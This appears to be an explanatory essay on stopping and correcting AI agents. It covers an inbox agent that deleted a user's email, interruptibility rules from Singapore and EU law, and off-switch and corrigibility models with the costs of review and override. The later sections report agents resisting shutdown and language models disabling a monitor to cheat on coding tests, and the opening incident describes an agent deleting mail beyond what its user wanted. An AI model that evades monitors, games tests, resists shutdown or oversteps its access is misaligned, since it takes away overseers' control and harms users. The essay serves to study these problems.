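| Reversing: someone restores the earlier state | Good changes made along with the bad ones | Effects that can't be undone, such as a sent email |

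When Yue ended every process, she would also have stopped any archiving still under way in her other accounts. IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles rather than one that can do everything, mainly to limit damage if something goes wrong. This would also make stopping less disruptive, since the user could end one job and leave the rest running.

### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a set of research priorities for AI safety, published in July with more than 100 contributors, including Yue, from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles. One is interruptibility, which means that people can "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so.

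Developers are supposed to build the shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's own loop of reasoning and acting. They should also let people redirect an agent without ending the workflow, and provide graduated responses, from slowing or pausing the agent to isolating it and shutting it down. The people or organisations that use the agent decide how serious a problem must be for each response. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

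One of the report's examples is an IBM framework that starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools. It can then cut off the agent's access to sensitive resources, and it keeps a permanent kill switch for critical cases. Even the mildest step, the rate limit, would have helped Yue. A limit of ten deletions a minute would have held the agent to about 30 deletions in the three minutes she spent typing, and it would have been in effect before she noticed anything.

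The rule about reversing effects is harder to apply to Yue's case. She controlled the Mac mini, but the emails were on Google's servers, so whether she could restore them depended on Gmail having a trash folder. The companion report also describes a Google Cloud proposal to bundle an agent's actions so that people can undo them together. That would be quicker than picking hundreds of messages out of the trash, but it also works only if the service that holds the data allows people to undo the changes.

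### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the voluntary Singapore principles, the European Union's AI Act is law. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect when it isn't working properly and stay aware that they may rely on it too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

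The Singapore principle is stricter than Article 14 about how the control is built. Article 14 doesn't require the stop to work without the agent's cooperation, so a typed phrase that worked reliably could arguably count as a "similar procedure". But Article 14 also covers the person's ability to notice a problem, which the Singapore report deals with mostly under other principles.

The article applies only to high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and others are part of products that have their own EU safety rules. Tidying a personal inbox is not a high-risk use, but the article would normally cover an agent sold for screening job applications.

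None of these systems has to comply yet. The rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to those in products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

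The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the separate rules for machinery. People who work with an AI-controlled machine should therefore still have a right to similar oversight under a different law.

### Whether a person can use the control

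If Article 14 had applied to Yue's agent, it would have called for a stop she could use from wherever she was supervising it. The stop that worked was on the Mac mini, which she was close enough to run to. If she had been on a train, she would have had to think to revoke the agent's access to her account, or ask someone at home to unplug the computer.

She noticed the deletions in time to save some of her email because the agent was posting its commands in the chat. According to OpenClaw's help page, users can hide such messages, and most appear only when the user has turned on more detailed output. Hiding them makes the chat easier to read, but a user who does so might not find out about a mass deletion until they next open the inbox. IMDA sensibly advises against leaving an agent with broad privileges unsupervised for long periods, but people use these agents largely because they don't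 have to watch them.

Limits that don't depend on anyone noticing a problem would have protected Yue better. An agent that only makes suggestions needs to read email but not delete it, and Gmail can give an app read-only access. IMDA recommends restricting what an agent can do within each application. It also recommends that the system enforce approval for irreversible actions, because the agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions. The rule that Yue's agent saved to its memory should survive compaction, but it still works only if the model follows it.

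A person who notices a problem and can reach the control may still hesitate to use it. Suppose that stopping an agent would throw away two hours of progress, while letting a faulty one continue would cause ten hours of repairs. If the person can't tell whether anything is wrong, stopping is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 20%. If they can instead pause the agent and check its work in six minutes, pausing is worthwhile when the chance is above 1%. Someone who has only a kill switch will therefore reasonably let an agent they suspect is faulty run for longer. This is a strong argument for the graduated responses in the Singapore principle, because people are more likely to use a quick pause early enough to prevent some of the damage.

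### When stopping does harm

An abrupt stop can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving a traveller to a later flight. If the traveller stops it after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one, they have no seat. An agent stopped halfway through paying a company's staff may leave some people unpaid, with no clear record of who they are.

This is a good reason to let some steps finish. OpenClaw delays delivering a message for a similar reason, to keep the result of each command together with the request that led to it. But the emails in Yue's inbox didn't depend on one another, so the agent could have stopped after any of them without making things worse. Waiting ten seconds before stopping might save the trip in the flight example, but the inbox agent would move another 20 emails to the trash in that time.

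Article 14's "safe state" and the word "safely" in the Singapore principle both allow for this problem, but neither gives guidance for cases where the agent can't reach a safe state quickly. A partial solution is to offer two controls, one that finishes the current step and then stops, and one that stops immediately. The person then has to judge whether finishing the step or interrupting it would do more harm, possibly in a few seconds and without knowing exactly what the agent is doing.

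Developers can make that choice easier by changing the order of the steps. If the agent buys the new ticket before it cancels the old one, a stop between the two leaves the traveller with an extra ticket to cancel, which is much better than having none. Databases can treat a group of changes as a single unit, so that an interruption leaves either all of them or none in place. An agent that works across an airline's website, a bank and an inbox usually can't get that guarantee, because no single system controls all three.

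## The off-switch game when intervention has a price

A more capable agent than Summer Yue's could have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. An agent that has to clear an inbox will clear more of it if nobody can stop it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out this problem formally. To count as corrigible, an agent must at least:

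- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- refrain from trying to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or report the fault
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

To show how hard this is, they consider an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected score. It scores points for its normal task until someone presses its shutdown button, and after that for shutting down. If shutting down earns too few points, the agent does better by keeping people away from the button, and if it earns too many, by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

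One possible fix is to compensate the agent so that it expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. It then has no reason to make a press more or less likely, but it also has no reason to put effort into keeping the button useful. For example, an agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site would leave out the feature that halts the machines on command if including it took any extra effort.

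The compensation also rewards an agent for cheating by arranging its own shutdown when it would otherwise score badly. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses its off switch on tails, heads becomes the only result without a shutdown. The compensation then rises to 10, and so does the agent's expected score.

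Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements, and they ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its ability to shut down. "At all costs" would be a bad answer, because the agent might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Their question concerns the burden that correction places on the agent, and their model doesn't include the burden on the person.

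### Act, switch off or ask

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the agent has a different aim. It tries to do what is best for a particular person, but it isn't sure what that is. When it has an action in mind, it can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

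The action has some value to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows the value and chooses well will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Asking is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better than both on average if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

This example, which isn't from the paper, shows by how much. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1.

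| The agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 | 5 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Ask a person who chooses well | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |

The agent is 90% sure that the action is good, and asking is still worth 4 more than acting. In general, the advantage of asking over the next best choice is

Δ = min(*G*, *H*),

where *G* is the probability of a good action times its average value, and *H* is the probability of a bad one times its average harm. Asking gains *G* compared with switching off and saves *H* compared with acting. The agent would otherwise take the better of those two options, so the advantage is the smaller number. Here *G* is 9 and *H* is 4.

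As the agent becomes more certain, the advantage of asking shrinks. If the chance of a bad action falls to 1%, acting is worth 9.5 and asking is worth 9.9. If the agent is completely certain, asking gains nothing.

The result also requires the person's choice to carry information. If the person pressed the switch at random, asking would amount to choosing randomly between acting and switching off, and could never beat the better of the two. An agent in this game accepts being switched off because it treats the person's decision, unlike an accidental shutdown, as evidence that the action was bad.

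Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty alone isn't enough to make an agent accept being switched off. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to complain if it does something alarming. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and study them to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it wasn't uncertain about the definition of its goal, which was where the programmers had made their mistake.

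Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit. In their game, the agent can learn about the action's value only from the person at the switch. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

### When the person makes mistakes

A self-driving car carrying a lone toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that asking can be worse than acting. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a fault or respond sensibly.

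For adults, they use a simple model of error in which people make mistakes more often when less depends on the decision. The probability that the person allows an action worth *U* is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means more random choices. In the example, acting at once is worth 5 throughout, but the value of asking depends on β:

| β | Good actions allowed | Bad actions stopped | Value of asking |
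|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 9.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 98% | 6.5 |
| 20 | 62% | 88% | 5.1 |
| 25 | 60% | 83% | 4.7 |

In the last row, the person still stops five out of six bad actions, but asking is now worse than acting because the person also stops two out of five good ones.

People who answer permission prompts tend to make the opposite mistake, as Anthropic's testers did when they stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Someone who stops that share of the bad actions in the example, and never stops a good one, raises the expected value only from 5 to about 5.5. Asking this person does no harm, but is worthwhile only if the question takes very little of their time.

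A designer might respond by making the agent less sure of itself so that it asks more. An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but one that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less for its user, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Milli and colleagues, who found a similar tradeoff with obedience. When people make mistakes, an agent that always follows their literal instructions can serve them less well than one that acts on what they want.

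### Charging for the review and for the override

So far, the person has been able to look at a proposal and stop it at no cost. The invented example can include a cost for each, measured in the same units as the action's value.

Suppose first that every review lowers the value of asking by *c*, perhaps because the person has to read a long code change. Asking is then worth 9 − *c*. Once *c* exceeds 4, asking is worth less than acting, so an agent that is trying to help should stop asking. This limit of 4 is the same Δ as before. LookOut's rule for when to act allowed for the nuisance of a question in a similar way.

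Suppose that looking is free but stopping the action costs *k*. The person may have to restore files, for example, or lose good work along with the bad. Asking is worth 9 − 0.1*k*, because the person needs to stop only one action in ten. When *k* reaches 40, stopping a bad action costs as much as the harm it would do. Above 40, the person lets the action go ahead even after seeing that it is bad.

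| Cost per review or override | Value of asking if each review costs this much | Value of asking if each override costs this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 5, the same as acting | 8.6 |
| 6 | 3, so the agent acts instead | 8.4 |
| 20 | below zero, so the agent acts instead | 7 |
| 40 | below zero, so the agent acts instead | 5, the same as acting |
| 60 | below zero, so the agent acts instead | 5, because the person never overrides |

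The person loses points on a review every time the agent asks, but loses points on an override only when the action is bad. Losing one more point on each review therefore lowers the average result as much as losing ten more on each override. Designers who care only about the average result should usually try to reduce the loss from reviews first.

High override costs are harder to notice than high review costs, however. When reviews cost too much, the agent visibly stops asking. When overrides cost too much, the agent still proposes every action, waits for an answer and would obey a "no", but the person reads each proposal and approves it, so the working off switch doesn't change what happens. A record of this would show an obedient agent with a 100% approval rate, although one action in ten does serious harm.

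The person is acting reasonably, as Aghion and Tirole's boss does when leaving small mistakes alone. But deciding case by case can hide a larger loss. If ten actions each do 30 units of harm and each override costs 40, no single override is worthwhile, so the person allows all ten and loses 300. One correction to the agent's instructions that prevented all ten would be worth making even if it cost 200.

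The two costs also interact. If stopping a bad action costs *k*, a review can save at most 0.1 × (40 − *k*). That is 4 when overrides cost nothing, but only 1 when they cost 30. Making overrides easier therefore also gives people more reason to review proposals.

If a better agent takes only one bad action in a hundred, a review is worth at most 0.4, but stopping a bad action is still worth up to 40. People would stop a bad action if they knew about it, but they can no longer justify reviewing actions to find one. They then need another way to notice bad actions, such as an alarm or an agent that asks only when it has a particular reason for doubt.

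### Models that include these costs

People can lose control of an agent that doesn't resist them, if they trust it too much or have too many decisions to check. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calls this passive loss of control, a term from the International AI Safety Report. The paper extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses to act or ask, while the person chooses to trust or oversee it. The person can correct the agent only if it asks and the person has chosen to oversee it. Both lose points for each question, each act of oversight and each unsafe action.

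In one test, the agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the route, so each correction was a random safe move. As the two learned to coordinate with practice, oversight fell from about half of all steps to 28%, and the agent stopped entering the lava.

The overseer was a program, though, and questions and oversight each carried a penalty of 0.1, compared with 50 for entering lava. With penalties that small, oversight is almost always worth having wherever there is danger. The test doesn't show what would happen if the penalty for corrections were nearly as large as the penalty for the harm.

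Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, the person doesn't lose when the agent gains by acting instead of asking. One condition is that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. This condition may not hold for a programmer who stays familiar with the code partly by answering the agent's questions.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) considers an agent that knows something the person can't see. For example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf when it detects that the shelf's bracket is failing, which the operator can't see. The operator puts the chance of a fault at 30%, and values the action at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The action's expected value to the operator is therefore +49, so the operator would approve it.

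If the operator treats a question from the robot as routine, asking achieves nothing and costs 100, so the robot doesn't ask and the load falls. But if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator takes the question as a warning and stops the robot. Asking is then worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that the operator would want to prevent the harm.

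Tong concludes that designers should make questions credible, or rare enough to be informative. Rarer, more informative questions also justify a higher cost per review. In the invented example, suppose the agent can tell that half its actions are certainly good and asks only about the rest. Asking then remains worthwhile until each review costs 8, twice the earlier limit. But the agent has to be right about which actions are good, because nobody will review those.

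### Do definitions of corrigibility cover the price?

An agent can meet all four of Soares and colleagues' requirements and still be too burdensome to correct. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result, in which an agent waits for permission, reports truthfully and leaves its off switch alone, but still does harm because the overseer approves everything. In the proof, the harmful action is worth −2 and switching off is worth −1. The proof assumes that the overseer isn't vigilant, but a careful overseer would also approve the action if overriding the agent carried a penalty greater than 1.

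Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the word much more broadly in a 2017 post also called *Corrigibility*. Christiano wants AI systems that help people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises and stay in effective control of their resources. An agent whose errors were laborious to fix would be a poor helper by this standard, so the definition covers the effort of correction, although it sets no limit on it.

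Christiano's agent switches off because its overseer wants it to in the short term. But the overseer may also want fewer interruptions, as Claude Code's users did when they turned off their prompts. An agent that follows such wishes can make people's lives easier while they gradually lose track of its work. It would need to give weight to their wish to stay in control even when they were tired of exercising that control.

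Christiano also expects a roughly corrigible agent to become more corrigible over time, because it helps people correct its remaining faults. To the extent that this improvement depends on people making the corrections, it would stall once the remaining faults were each too small to be worth fixing.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) directly accounts for the demands on a person's attention. It describes an agent whose only goal is to ensure that the person it answers to can correct it. In one scenario, the agent notices some odd thoughts of its own and decides that they probably aren't faults. It doesn't mention them, because distracting the person from something more important would be "subtly disempowering them". This is a sensible way to account for the attention a review takes, but it relies on the agent to judge which of its odd thoughts matter, and if it misjudges a real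 fault, the person won't hear about it.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a more exact definition. The agent must shut down when asked and ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that the person asks for a shutdown whenever they have reason to expect that continuing would be worse than stopping. An agent could meet both requirements by making itself indispensable, so that stopping it would always be worse. Carey and Everitt therefore also require caution, which means that a shutdown must not, on average, leave the person worse off than a neutral level of zero.

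Caution comes closest to limiting the cost of an override, but the cost it allows rises with the value of the agent's earlier work. Suppose an agent has already done work worth 100. Its next action would do 40 of harm, and stopping it would cost 60. Continuing leaves the person with 60 and stopping leaves them with 40, so a vigilant person has no reason to stop it. If they did, the agent would obey and they would still be above zero. The agent therefore meets all three requirements, and the harmful action goes ahead. Without the earlier work, stopping would leave the person at −60, and the agent would fail the caution requirement.

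The definition also doesn't account for the effort of supervising the agent, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge must be constant and may be impractical. They consider an alternative in which the agent shuts down whenever it should, with or without an instruction. This saves the person's time, but the agent may not respect a change of mind. It could correctly work out what someone used to want and carry on after they had come to care more about being obeyed.

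*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) presents a method that takes almost any goal and changes how the agent earns its reward. First, the method lets the agent refuse changes to its goal without penalty, so the agent gains nothing by trying to prevent them. Then it rewards each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent therefore earns the most reward by carrying on with its task as before and accepting any change, including shutdown, that arrives through a designated channel.

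Hudson tested a version of this by giving instructions to three language models. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% with the transformed goal. The change made them accept being stopped, but they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases.

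The transformed goal also makes an agent accept an override partway through an action. Hudson calls a goal interruptible if the possibility of such an override never changes what the agent does. The agent won't rush to finish a job before someone can stop it, but it won't prepare for an interruption either. In the flight example, it might cancel the old ticket before buying the new one if that were slightly quicker.

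The method therefore removes the agent's reason to make intervention costly on purpose, but intervention can still be costly by accident. Hudson notes that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. Hudson relies on the agent's original goal to keep people informed and make shutdown harmless. A designer could, for example, penalise the agent whenever the traveller has no valid ticket, but someone would have to foresee the problem, as with any other agent.

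### Making intervention cheap for the wrong people

If it's easy to stop an agent or change its goal, it's also easy to do so by mistake or for a bad reason, so a toddler's parents would rather have an off switch that takes some effort to reach. Hudson warns that someone could redirect a corrigible AI from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves private interests. Carey and Everitt likewise accept that designers must sometimes limit users' control because users may ask for harmful things.

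A price on overrides can prevent some mistaken ones. In the invented example, suppose one good action in ten looks slightly harmful at a glance, as if worth −5. If overrides are free, the person stops these actions as well as the bad ones, and asking is worth 8.1 instead of 9. If an override costs just over 5, the person lets these good actions through but still stops the bad ones, and asking is worth about 8.5. An "Are you sure?" confirmation box works in roughly this way.

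A price on intervention filters people by how much they expect to gain, and a saboteur may expect to gain a lot. At a price of 40, someone trying to prevent 30 of harm gives up, while someone who stands to make 100 from disrupting the work goes ahead. Raising the price therefore discourages small honest corrections before it discourages sabotage with a large payoff.

Checking who is intervening is a better safeguard against sabotage. Hudson's designated channels allow for this, provided someone decides who may use them and what those people may change. The checks can also be stricter where a wrongful intervention could do more harm. For most agents, a mistaken pause wastes a few minutes, so nearly anyone affected by the agent's work could have a pause button. A change to the agent's goal can do lasting damage, so it might need a second person's approval. Where even a pause could be dangerous,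 as with an agent that controls an electricity network, the pause button needs more protection.

Identity checks also add effort to honest interventions. Signing in once in the morning adds almost none to each override during the day, but having to find a password while an agent is deleting files adds effort when the person has the least time.
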